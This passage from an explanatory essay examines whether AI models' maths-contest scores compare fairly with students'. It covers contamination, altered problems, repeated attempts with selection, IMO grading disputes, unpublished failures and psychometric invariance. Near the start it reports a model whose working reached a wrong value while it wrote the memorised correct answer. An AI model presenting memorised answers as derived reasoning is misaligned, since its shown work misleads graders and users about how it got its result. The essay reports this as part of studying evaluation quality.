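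Claude correctly reached 27,904, then subtracted 1 for the empty set, which it had already excluded. This left 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but Claude wrote 237. Anthropic says this suggests memorisation, and it is hard to think of another explanation. Because 237 is the correct answer, grading only the final answer would have given Claude full marks.

Still, models forget much of what they train on. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added test questions to the training data of OLMo-7B, an earlier open model, repeating each one four times. This raised the model's accuracy on those questions by 17 points on average. They then trained it on ordinary data for 13% of the remaining run, which cut the gain by 87%, to about 2 points.

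The finding makes it less likely that a problem that appeared once, early in training, has much effect on the model's score. But Bordt and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on subjects other than contest mathematics. They also studied the first and longest stage of training, whereas developers often train intensively on mathematics problems near the end, which leaves the model less time to forget them.

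### The 2024 and 2025 AIME

Balunovic and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing models' scores on the 2024 AIME, which had been online for a year, with their scores on the new 2025 exam. They used students' results to correct for any difference in difficulty between the two exams.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 60% on the 2025 paper, which is also the cutoff for the top 10% of students. If that cutoff was 65% in 2024, the model should have scored about 65% on the 2024 paper. If it scored 80%, its 2024 score was about 15 points higher than expected.

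Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on the 2024 AIME by this method. QwQ-32B-Preview exceeded its expected score by nearly 60%, which Balunovic and colleagues call extreme contamination. They don't make clear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The model scored 33.3% in 2025, so if the two exams were about equally hard, its 2024 score would be over 90% on the first reading and a little over 50% on the second.

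The correction assumes that any change in difficulty affects models and students equally. For one model, a gap of 10 to 20 points could also be luck, since each year's AIME has only 30 problems and, at scores around 70%, the difference between two years has a standard error of about 12 points. Most models show the gap, but this is only weak evidence against luck because they all took the same problems. If the 2025 paper happened to suit models less than students, every model's score would fall.

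The mix of subjects probably can't explain a gap this large. Across MathArena's 2025 final-answer contests, models averaged 68.6% on number theory and 48.8% on combinatorics. At those rates, replacing three number theory problems with three in combinatorics would lower a model's AIME score by about 2 percentage points. Lowering it by 10 would require replacing 15 problems, half the total.

Two other findings also suggest contamination. Balunovic and colleagues attribute the much smaller gap on HMMT to that contest being less well known and so less likely to be in training data. In the completion test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the endings of six of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME and none from 2025. Contamination is therefore the best explanation for much of the gap, though its exact size is uncertain.

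The 2025 problems weren't entirely new either. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web with OpenAI's Deep Research tool and drew on a reader's reports. They found that eight of the 30 AIME problems and one HMMT problem closely resembled problems online. The first AIME problem, for example, is to find the bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. Those numbers equal b + 7 and 9b + 7, and someone had asked on Quora when b + 7 divides 9b + 7.

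Balunovic and colleagues say that the eight problems were mostly easier ones and didn't affect the overall results. That is plausible for strong models, which would have solved most of them anyway, but the eight could raise a weak model's score by up to 27 points. Students could also have read the same web pages, so this exposure doesn't necessarily put them at a disadvantage.

The problem about the divisors of 2025 is one of the eight, because an older forum question also involves counting sets with the same least common multiple. But Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after the contest, so its training data could have included the AIME problem itself. GPT-5 came out six months after the contest, which casts some doubt on its lead over the top 1% of students.

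### Altering old problems

Changing the numbers in a problem should reveal whether a model has memorised the answer. Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) built *Putnam-AXIOM*, a benchmark of 522 Putnam problems with answers that a program can check, and wrote programs to alter 100 of them. The programs changed only the variable names and wording in 63 problems, which kept the answers the same, and also changed the constants in the other 37.

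One of the altered problems, from the 2011 Putnam, asks how many points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 2011 cannot be the endpoint of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053. The altered version raises the upper limit to 4680, which changes the answer to 23,398. A model that had memorised only the original answer would fail, but one that remembered the published solution could substitute the new limit, because both answers equal five times the limit minus 2.

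The best model that Gulati and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.9% on the 522 original problems. They also compared its scores on the 100 altered problems and on the original versions of those problems. They report the drop as 19.6 points, or 46.8% in relative terms, in their summary, but as 17% in their results section. The 46.8% appears to be 19.6 divided by 41.9, the score on all 522 problems rather than the 100 they altered, so the size of the relative drop is unclear. The other eighteen models also did worse on the altered problems, and for ten of them the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores did not overlap.

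Gulati and colleagues also contaminated a model on purpose, to see whether the altered problems could be used to detect it. The model's score on the originals rose from 23% to 80%, while its score on the altered versions rose from 12% to 33%. The gap grew from 11 points to 47, so a large gap can be a sign of memorisation. But the score on the altered versions also nearly tripled, so altering the problems removed only part of the unfair advantage.

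A drop in scores can also have other causes. Hao and colleagues made five versions of every Putnam problem in their collection. Four only renamed the quantities, sometimes misleadingly, such as by calling a volume "surfacearea". The fifth changed the setting and the answer but kept the plan of the proof. Renaming lowered the scores of the 18 models they tested, including the strongest, only a little, while changing the setting lowered them much more.

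Some of that larger drop may simply reflect harder mathematics. In a problem from the 1938 Putnam about the shape of a buoy, the ratio of height to radius is 2√5/5. In the rewritten version, the ratio x satisfies

15x³ − 32x² + 96x − 128 = 0,

and is about 1.552. A student who knew the original solution well could still make a mistake with the cubic. To know how much of the drop was due to memorisation, researchers would need to give both versions to students who had seen neither.

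Gulati and colleagues assume that training data taken from the web probably includes the original problems, but Hao and colleagues say that most of the problems from before 2017 were available only as scans of printed books, so their exact text is unlikely to have been in training data. If Hao and colleagues are right, memorised wording can't explain much of the drop on older problems.

Other tests have found little effect from rewording. *MathConstruct* (2025), by several of MathArena's researchers, used GPT-4o to rephrase a set of olympiad-style problems and found that models' scores on the two versions were very close. One of the twelve models, o1-mini, scored 4.0 points lower on the rephrased problems, with a margin of error of 3.6, but one such result among twelve could easily be chance. The researchers had already modified many of the problems when they built the benchmark, so they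 expected little contamination. Hao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Golikov and colleagues, which made 13 kinds of textual change to AIME problems and found leading models largely unaffected.

### Writing new problems

Writing new problems avoids the need to disguise old ones. Bieganowski and colleagues wrote 96 with Google DeepMind, forming eight imitation Putnam papers of twelve problems each. Six models tried every problem, producing 576 solutions. The researchers and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro each marked all the solutions. The researchers used only the human marks in their analysis and left the comparison with Gemini's marks for later work.

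The table shows how much worse each model did on the real 2024 Putnam, in average points per problem out of 10.

| Model | New problems | 2024 Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| o3-mini | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Memorisation would tend to produce the opposite result, because the Putnam problems had been published and the others had not. Any benefit from memorising Putnam solutions was too small to outweigh the difference in difficulty. The new set also has a different mix of subjects. More than half of it is analysis, and it has no geometry or combinatorics, both of which MathArena found relatively hard for models.

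The comparison therefore can't measure contamination. Researchers would need students' scores on both sets to correct for differences in difficulty, as MathArena did with the AIME.

Newly written problems can also overlap with published mathematics. One of the 96 asks for a limit whose value is e. o4-mini solved it with a formula for the incomplete gamma function. The formula is on Wikipedia and makes the problem much easier. The grader decided that it wasn't common knowledge and that the model should have cited or derived it. A well-read student might also know the formula.

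Google DeepMind published the problems on 23 September 2025 with solutions and marks, so models trained after that date may have seen them. Keeping problems private makes them useful for longer, but then outsiders can't check the results. Balunovic and colleagues also point out that the owners of a private benchmark may give access to some organisations and not others.

### Testing models on release day

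MathArena's main remedy is to test models within hours or days of a contest. A model finished before the contest can't have trained on the problems or their solutions, and its developer can't have used them to choose between versions. This is the best of the three remedies for comparing models with people because students' scores on the same problems are often available.

Testing a model within days of a contest doesn't remove every advantage. The eight problems resembling AIME problems were online before the contest, and developers can still use earlier years' papers to choose the model version that does best on that kind of test. A company could in principle also update a model on its own servers between the contest and the test. Balunovic and colleagues consider this unlikely, because updating a model on new data normally takes longer than a few days.

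A model with internet access could look up the solutions without having trained on them. MathArena therefore turns off web search for its research-level problems, which come from published papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* acknowledges that this makes the test less like ordinary use, where people often let models search.

Contest problems are also new to AI models for only a short time. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 HMMT, but it came out in April, about two months after those contests. Its developer may have kept the problems out of the training data, but the contest dates no longer guarantee that the model hadn't seen them. Examiners write new problems every year because students, too, may have seen the old ones.

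The 2025 Putnam is the best evidence that the top models' high scores don't come from memorised problems. MathArena used models and agents that were available at the time of the contest, and DeepSeek's system scored about 103 points. That was 15 points below DeepSeek's result on the 2024 paper. Contamination may account for some of the drop, but the system can't have memorised solutions to the 2025 problems.

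## Time, tools, attempts and cost: whether the conditions were comparable

The 2025 Putnam problems were new to both DeepSeek's system and the students, but the two worked under very different conditions. An examination sets the same conditions for everyone, so people rarely mention them when they compare two students, whereas someone who tests a model has to choose each condition.

| Condition | In a supervised contest | In a test of a model |
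|---|---|---|
| Time | The same fixed hours for everyone | Minutes or days, on one computer or thousands |
| Wording | Everyone reads the official paper | People may translate or rewrite the problems first |
| Reference material | None | Sometimes solved problems, hints or the web |
| Calculation | By hand | The model may run code or a proof checker |
| Attempts | One script | Sometimes dozens of separate attempts at each problem |
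| Choosing the answer | The student decides alone | A second model, a proof checker or a person may choose |
| Counting | Every script counts, even a blank one | The developer can see the score before deciding whether to publish it |

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, illustrated how much these choices matter in a Mastodon post after the 2025 IMO. He imagined a national team whose leader gives the students several days for each problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, and lets them use textbooks, software and the internet. The six students work together, the leader steers them away from unproductive approaches, and only the best of their solutions goes to the markers. The students still write every solution, but a team that might miss bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under these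 conditions.

Tao also imagined putting the students in a machine where months pass during a 4.5-hour session. A company can do something similar by running a model on many computers at once. Thirty-two copies working for 4.5 hours do 144 hours of work in total. If a company says its system kept to the time limit, we know how long people waited for the answer but very little about how much work went into it.

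### What many attempts can add

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, the chance that at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%.

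The model still has to choose which of its 32 proofs to submit. If it picks one at random, its chance of success is 10% again. To do better, it has to tell correct proofs from wrong ones, and the gain depends on how well it does this.

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct proofs, and the model submits one of the accepted proofs at random. The table shows how often the submitted proof would be correct, still with p = 0.1 and 32 attempts.

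| Share of wrong proofs the checker accepts | Chance that the submitted proof is correct |
|---|---|
| 20% | 33% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 88% |
| 0% | 95% |

Wrong proofs are nine times as common as correct ones here, so a checker that accepts one wrong proof in five accepts more wrong proofs than correct ones. Lean accepts practically no wrong proofs, which is why systems that write in Lean can benefit so much from repeated attempts. DeepSeek's system had no such checker for its prose proofs on the 2024 Putnam, so it checked each proof 64 times.

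The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by one model often fail for the same reason. If a model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others, it averages 10%, and extra attempts add nothing. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem in half the set and no chance on the rest would also average 10%, but 32 attempts and a perfect checker would raise its score only to about 50%, well short of 97%.

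### The 2024 and 2025 Olympiads

Google DeepMind's result at the 2024 IMO is hard to compare with the students' results because the conditions were so different. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system then took two to three days to solve four of the six. According to Google DeepMind (2024), IMO gold medallists Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions under the contest's rules. The score was 28 out of 42, one point below the cutoff for gold.

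In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points, for solving the first five of the six problems. Both used language models that read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary prose. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, considered Google's result much more impressive than its 2024 result, because a single model had solved the problems within the time limit without anyone translating them.

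Google still gave its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints on how to approach IMO questions, whereas students have to rely on memory for such things in the exam. The model could also explore several possible solutions at once and combine them.

OpenAI said its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. The model also followed many lines of reasoning at once, according to Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said this took a lot of computing power but didn't disclose the cost.

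The two companies also had their work marked differently. OpenAI didn't formally enter the contest, and no official markers assessed its proofs. Three former IMO medallists marked them separately and then agreed on the scores. Google submitted its proofs to IMO coordinators, who also mark the students' scripts.

Courthouse News' *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top math contest* (2025) reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score and said graders had found the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. He did not vouch for the methods behind the score.

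Five students scored 42, so neither company's system, at 35, matched the best contestants. The Express Tribune reports that 67 of the 630 contestants reached that year's gold-medal cutoff of 35 points. Evan Chen's *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) reports that 45 of them scored exactly 35. So 22 students beat the two AI systems, 45 tied with them and 563 scored lower.

Many students tied because the first five problems were fairly accessible and the sixth was extremely hard. Chen, who helped to mark problem 3, solved it in about an hour, although he normally feels lucky to solve a problem in that position within 4.5 hours. A problem of intermediate difficulty might have separated the two systems from each other or from the 45 students.

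Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do. In May 2025, for instance, Google had reported that the same kind of system could solve a USAMO problem with a difficulty rating of 30. On this view, the 35 points confirmed what earlier results had suggested but didn't show how the systems would do on harder problems.

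### What selection did for public models

MathArena gave the same six problems to publicly available models. Each model produced 32 solutions to each problem, and a selection step chose one for human marking. In July 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31%, or 13 points. Siddhartha Gadgil's blog post *AI for Mathematics: A Snapshot* (July 2025) records this result and MathArena's verdict, "Not Even Bronze". In the later study by Balunovic and colleagues, the best score was 16 points.

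MathArena estimated that the models would have scored under 10%, or about four points, without the selection step. If that is right, selection roughly tripled the best model's score in July. The formula above can't predict the size of this gain, because the scores include partial credit and the attempts weren't independent. But the result shows that a model's score may depend as much on how many solutions it can discard as on the quality of a typical solution.

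Descriptions of this test disagree. Epoch AI calls it best-of-4 and credits Gemini with solving one problem, while Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American that none of the models produced a completely correct solution. Chen says a public model solved problem 3 consistently. MathArena usually has people mark four answers to each problem, so Epoch AI may have looked at the best of those four and Riehl at the averages.

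The companies' private models differed from the public ones, but they may also have had far more computing power and a better way of choosing between attempts. Without knowing the number of attempts and the amount of computing, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the gap between 16 points and 35 came from the models themselves.

### The coordinators' objections

In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), one of that year's graders objects to the phrase "officially graded", saying that asking a few coordinators to check some proofs is very different from sending them through the contest's full marking process. At a dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of one AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark solutions on the spot.

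The normal process takes much longer. Coordinators first solve the problem themselves and agree on a marking scheme. They and the national team leaders then read the scripts separately and meet to settle each score. Chen describes meetings in 2025 where the coordinators had to call over the person in charge of the problem to confirm that the scheme was really that strict.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different account. Willison quotes him as saying that IMO coordinators and experts had "officially graded and certified" the company's results. The Express Tribune also reports that IMO judges certified the results of companies that cooperated with the contest. Both accounts can be true if coordinators marked the proofs carefully but outside the process they used for students.

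Myers had raised the problem before the contest in an online discussion with Buzzard (Myers and Buzzard, 2025). He argued that a fair comparison with human scores requires the marking schemes used for the students, which aren't public, so companies that wanted a fair comparison should have arranged for coordinators to mark their systems' work after the students' work.

Both companies scored exactly 35, so losing one point for a small gap in a proof would have meant a silver. The three medallists who graded OpenAI's proofs didn't have the official marking schemes, and the scheme for problem 3 was strict, so OpenAI's gold is less certain than the claim that its model solved five problems. Both companies published their proofs, so anyone with the right training can check that claim.

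Chen considers medal comparisons between people and computers "more distracting than helpful" and advises readers to study the problems and solutions instead. That is good advice for a mathematician, but most people who read that an AI has won gold can't follow it, so they depend on others to describe the conditions accurately.

*IMO 2025*, a post by a grader, calls for future tests to have public rules set by somebody outside the AI companies. It also warns that the content of the IMO changes a lot from year to year, so Google's rise from 28 points to 35 isn't a precise measure of progress. The conditions changed too, but the later system had less time and less help with the wording, which makes its higher score more impressive.

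### Perfect scores in 2026

The conditions for AI systems were clearer at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported scores of 42 out of 42, which only seven of the 666 contestants achieved. According to GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, companies received the problems after the students' exam and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human help and that the IMO's organisers marked its solutions.

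These rules meet several of the objections from 2025, but they don't make the conditions equal. According to Xiaohongshu's own description, summarised in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026), the company built a special program around a version of its model. The program generated proofs repeatedly and used tools to evaluate and improve them. Students had no tools and nobody to check their work.

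Van Weelie also corrects some reports that credited the perfect score to dots3-note Preview, a model Xiaohongshu released in August 2026. A different version of the model earned the score while working inside the special program, so someone who downloads the public model shouldn't expect the same result. Neither van Weelie nor GMA Network gives a cost for the run, and the details about marking come from Xiaohongshu rather than Huawei.

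Other people tested public models on the same problems. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, said on LinkedIn that four systems had each scored 42: one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom Math, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, tested eight models and published their solutions. The table comes from its *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026).

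| Model | Best score out of 42 | Price of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | $0.23 |

The gold cutoff in 2026 was 29, so Cline concluded that DeepSeek V4 Flash had won gold for 12 cents. The median student scored 16, the same as the weakest model in the table.

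The 12-cent gold depends heavily on how Cline scored the models. Cline ran every model several times and kept its best score on each problem, which no contestant can do. For example, suppose a model always gets full marks on three problems, and on each of the other three gets 4 points a quarter of the time and 1 point otherwise. It would average about 26 points on a single run, but with four runs and its best score kept on each problem, it would average about 30 and usually reach a gold-medal score.

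These figures are invented, and Cline doesn't say how many runs each model had. But DeepSeek V4 Flash's actual results were full marks on three problems and between 2 and 4 points on each of the others, so it needed partial credit to reach gold, and it cleared the cutoff by one point.

This kind of selection is also more generous than ordinary best-of-n. In MathArena's test, the selection step had to choose a solution before anyone marked it. Cline chose after the marking, as if a student could sit the exam several times and keep the highest official mark for each question. The 12-cent price may also understate the cost of the 30 points, because it covers only the best single run and the points may have come from more than one.

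The marking adds more uncertainty. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the proofs without being told which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. Gemini had overmarked Claude's incomplete USAMO proofs by 19 percentage points when it was the only judge. A much smaller error would move a score of 30 below the cutoff.

Cline's result for GPT-5.6 Sol is much better supported. Cline says that other groups got the same perfect score with different set-ups, and a perfect score involves no disputes over partial credit. The result for Kimi K3 is less clear, since it scored 42 in Das's test and 35 in Cline's. The difference could come from the instructions, the number of attempts, the marking or luck.

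### Results that nobody publishes

The IMO and the Putnam count everyone who sits the exam, so the 2025 Putnam median includes the 1,712 students who scored zero. Students can't withdraw after seeing their marks, but a company that tests a model privately can withhold the result.

In Tao's thought experiment, if none of the students finds a satisfactory solution, the team leader withdraws the team, and nobody learns that it took part. Tao said he wouldn't comment on any AI competition result if the company hadn't disclosed its methods in advance.

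The formula for repeated attempts shows why he insists on advance disclosure. Suppose 20 groups each test a system that has a 10% chance of reaching gold. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only successful groups make announcements, then even if every group is honest, the public will probably read about a gold medal from a system that would fail nine times out of ten.

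There is no sign that the 2025 results were lucky in this way. Google and OpenAI got the same score, and the start-up Harmonic proved as many problems in Lean. Harmonic's *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* describes the system behind these proofs, which the company made public. ByteDance solved four problems in Lean. According to Riehl, these Lean systems needed days, and people had to rewrite the questions for them. Still, several groups using different methods are unlikely to have all been lucky on the same exam.

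Leaving out failed attempts also makes solutions look cheaper than they were. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it had tried 100 problems at that price, the ten solutions would have cost an average of $20,000 each, including the failures. This wouldn't affect whether the proofs are correct, but someone deciding whether to pay for such a search needs to know the cost with failures included.

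Good reporting isn't difficult. Axiom stated both how many Putnam problems its system solved within the exam time and how many it solved in total, so readers can use whichever number suits their question. Cline published the scores of models that did badly and said that it had kept the best attempts.

### Why a user may not care

Someone who needs a proof cares about the price, the wait and the chance that the final proof is correct, and has little reason to care whether a model wrote one draft or 32. Computers can run many copies of a model at once, and a rule against doing so would hide this useful ability.

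Better conditions also can't fully explain AI's success at the IMO. Most people would solve none of the problems even with several days and textbooks. Gadgil wrote that a model scoring 31% was clearly smarter than he was, and perhaps smarter than most working mathematicians. By 2026, a public model could get full marks for about three dollars, so it is hard to argue that these scores depend on huge hidden budgets.

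Tao's objection applies to claims about how a model ranks among contestants or whether one company's system is better than another's. Those claims need equal conditions, or at least a full description of the differences. The reply supports a different kind of claim, about usefulness, such as that a model can solve olympiad problems faster and more cheaply than a person could.

When a comparison is used to claim that a model is useful, the price should include failed attempts and the work of finding the correct one. Thirty-two runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash at 12 cents each would cost about $3.90, more than the single run in which GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks. If a person has to read the proofs to find a good one, their time will probably cost more than all the computing.

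People should also be able to work as they normally do. An employer choosing between a mathematics graduate and a model would let the graduate use books, a computer and help from colleagues. If the model can use tools and try many times, a fair comparison is with people who can do the same, like the teams in Epoch AI's FrontierMath contest.

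## Whether equal scores mean equal ability

Suppose a student and a model sit the same new paper under the same conditions, and the same markers give both 67%. Their marks alone don't show that they are equally good at mathematics, because a mark can measure different things in different groups of test-takers.

Psychologists cannot measure mathematical reasoning directly, as they can height, so they infer it from people's answers. They call such an ability a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two criteria for it from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability give similar results, so a model that is above average on the MATH benchmark should also be above average on FrontierMath. Discriminant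 validity means that the results agree less with those from tests of other abilities. If models' scores on a mathematics test agreed as closely with their reading scores as with their scores on other mathematics tests, the mathematics and reading tests might both be measuring a general skill with text.

Many people who build benchmarks give little attention to whether equal scores mean equal ability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks. Only about half of the articles discussed validity, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area.

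Comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance, the condition that test-takers of equal ability have equal chances on each problem, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition that Meredith published in 1993. In terms of probability, it requires

P(answers | ability, group) = P(answers | ability).

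Once we know someone's ability, knowing their group shouldn't help us predict their answers. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a model a human test without checking this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Their main example is a personality test, which has no right answers. In mathematics, whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the model's 67% would still be accurate without invariance. But the lack of invariance would affect what we can infer from it about problems the model wasn't given.

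### Four out of six

The Rasch model, which dates from 1960, makes this more precise. It gives each test-taker an ability and each problem a difficulty, both on the same scale, and assumes that

chance of solving the problem = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

The chance of solving a problem depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. If an AI system found every problem easier than students do by the same amount, we could say that it had more ability. Their abilities are harder to compare when some problems are easier for the system than for students and others are harder.

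On a hypothetical exam with six problems, a student solves the four that students find easiest, and an AI solves the four that students find hardest.

| Problem | Difficulty for students | Student's estimated chance | Student | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 95% | Solved | Failed |
| 2 | −1 | 87% | Solved | Failed |
| 3 | 0 | 72% | Solved | Solved |
| 4 | 0 | 72% | Solved | Solved |
| 5 | 1 | 48% | Failed | Solved |
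| 6 | 2 | 26% | Failed | Solved |

The best estimate of the student's ability is about 0.94, because at that value the six chances add up to four. Any other student who solved four problems would get the same estimate, whichever four they were. Under the Rasch model, the chance of solving one particular set of problems and no others is proportional to

exp(ability × number solved − total difficulty of the problems solved).

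Ability appears only in the first term, where it multiplies the number solved. Once we know how many problems a student solved, we learn nothing more about their ability from knowing which ones, so a total score can stand for ability.

But some sets of four are much more common than others. The difficulties of the student's four problems add up to −3, and those of the AI's four add up to 3. Among students who solve exactly four problems, the student's set is therefore e⁶, or about 400, times as common as the AI's.

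One strange result could be luck, but if the AI kept getting results like this, the likely explanation would be that the problems have different difficulties for it than for students. Suppose the difficulties are exactly reversed, so that problem 1 has difficulty 2 for the AI and problem 6 has difficulty −2. Its estimated ability on its own scale is then also 0.94.

But the two equal estimates lead to different predictions. Suppose the next paper has two problems like problem 1, two like problem 2, one like problem 3, and one like problem 4. The student should solve about 5.1 of the six and the AI about 2.9. If problems like 5 and 6 replaced those like 1 and 2, the predictions would swap. A total score can represent ability in both groups only if each problem is equally difficult for both.

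Examiners can check whether equal scores mean equal ability among students. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) applies the Rasch model to a first-year mathematics exam and tests whether some questions were harder for particular subgroups, such as men or women, or students with less prior knowledge. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) explains that testers can remove questions that function differently in different groups. That works when there are only a few such questions, but if most problems on a Putnam paper functioned differently for students and models, removing them would leave very little of the exam.

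Much of the model data for such a check already exists. A Stanford site has released models' results on each of 1,734 problems from MathArena, the project run by Balunovic and colleagues. Researchers would also need students' results on each of those problems, since total scores don't show which problems were hard.

### What people and machines find hard

Axiom compared how its mathematicians and AxiomProver fared on the 2025 Putnam problems. Problem B2 is about the centre of mass of a region under a rising curve. The mathematicians considered B2 and the calculus problem A2 among the more approachable, but one simple step in the proof of B2 took more than 60 lines of Lean.

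Problem A6 defeated nearly all of the mathematicians. It defines a sequence by b₀ = 0 and

bₙ₊₁ = 2bₙ² + bₙ + 1,

so the sequence begins 0, 1, 4, 37, 2776. For every k ≥ 1, contestants have to take the term numbered 2ᵏ⁺¹, subtract twice the term numbered 2ᵏ, and show that the result is divisible by 2²ᵏ⁺² but not by 2²ᵏ⁺³. For k = 1, the result is 2776 − 2 × 4 = 2768 = 16 × 173, which is divisible by 16 but not by 32. One mathematician recognised the theory behind the problem and had the right idea, but AxiomProver was the one to finish the proof.

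AxiomProver took twice as long on A5 as on A6, although Axiom groups A5 with the problems that were easy for people. Judged by time, A5 was therefore the harder problem for AxiomProver, the reverse of the order for people, but it used more tokens on A6.

Axiom's account is weaker evidence about language models in general, because much of the work on A2, A5 and B2 came from having to write in Lean. A model that writes ordinary prose can skip most of that work. The comparison also used Axiom's own mathematicians, and undergraduates might have ranked the problems differently.

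AxiomProver's methods also differed from the mathematicians'. For problem B4, one mathematician found a proof that is best explained with a picture, while AxiomProver checked one case after another. Both proofs would earn ten points, but the mathematician and AxiomProver might do very differently on a related problem that has no helpful picture or has too many cases.

Human difficulty ratings predicted models' results on ordinary contest problems fairly well in 2025. Epoch AI combined ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares students for contests, with Evan Chen's ratings of olympiad problems. Public models scored above 95% on problems rated 5 or lower, and GPT-5 scored 69% on those rated 6. No model had solved a problem rated 9, though Epoch AI had only three of these.

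Those results are now out of date, because by 2026 the best models had perfect or nearly perfect scores on the USAMO and the IMO, which usually include problems rated 8 or 9. When a model solves almost every problem, its results no longer show which problems are harder for it.

Even in 2025, human difficulty ratings only moderately matched how hard the problems were for models. *RIDE* (2025) compares AoPS difficulty ratings with how often models solved the problems, and finds a rank correlation of −0.52. A value of −1 would mean that the models always did worse on problems people had rated as harder, and 0 would mean no relationship.

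Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, fitted similar statistical models to College Algebra answers from college students and six language models. Question characteristics estimated from GPT-3.5's answers correlated above 0.8 with those estimated from students' answers, so the questions that were hard for GPT-3.5 were mostly hard for students too. No single language model imitated a class well, because its repeated attempts varied too little in ability, but a mixture of models came closer.

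That is the best evidence here for measurement invariance, but it comes from old models and a fairly routine subject. Other results are less favourable. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tests 18 models on multiple-choice questions in three subjects and finds none reliable enough to replace people when testers try out new questions. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models estimated how hard questions would be for students, and larger models tended to agree with one another rather than with the students' actual results. This evidence is indirect, because estimating a question's difficulty is a different task from solving it.

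Ranking problems by difficulty seems to give related but different orders for people and models, and the relation is strong enough to make large leads meaningful. DeepSeek's system scored about 103 points on the 2025 Putnam, where the median student scored 2, and no plausible change in the mix of problems would close that gap. A lead of a few points could easily disappear on an exam with different problems.

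### What a mark predicts

Universities and employers use marks mainly to predict what else a student can do. A student with a high first-year mark will probably do well in later courses, can probably explain the material, and may be capable of research. A university can check these predictions against the records of earlier students. No such records exist for a new model, so each prediction has to be tested separately.

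The evidence on other courses is mixed. UCL students who did well in one module mostly did well in the rest, but GPT-4o was far ahead of the class in some modules and far behind in others. At Warwick, its marks were lower beyond the first year, but some students' marks also fall when the material gets harder.

How well a model solves problems is a poor guide to how well it explains its solutions. First Proof (2026), a project in which mathematicians test AI on unpublished research problems, graded correctness, exposition and citation separately in October 2026. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of ten problems, but a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

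The project's referees had noticed a related fault in June. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI solutions tended to explain the routine parts in great detail and rush through the hardest steps. A student who wrote this way would be a poor tutor even if all their answers were correct.

### Ten unpublished problems

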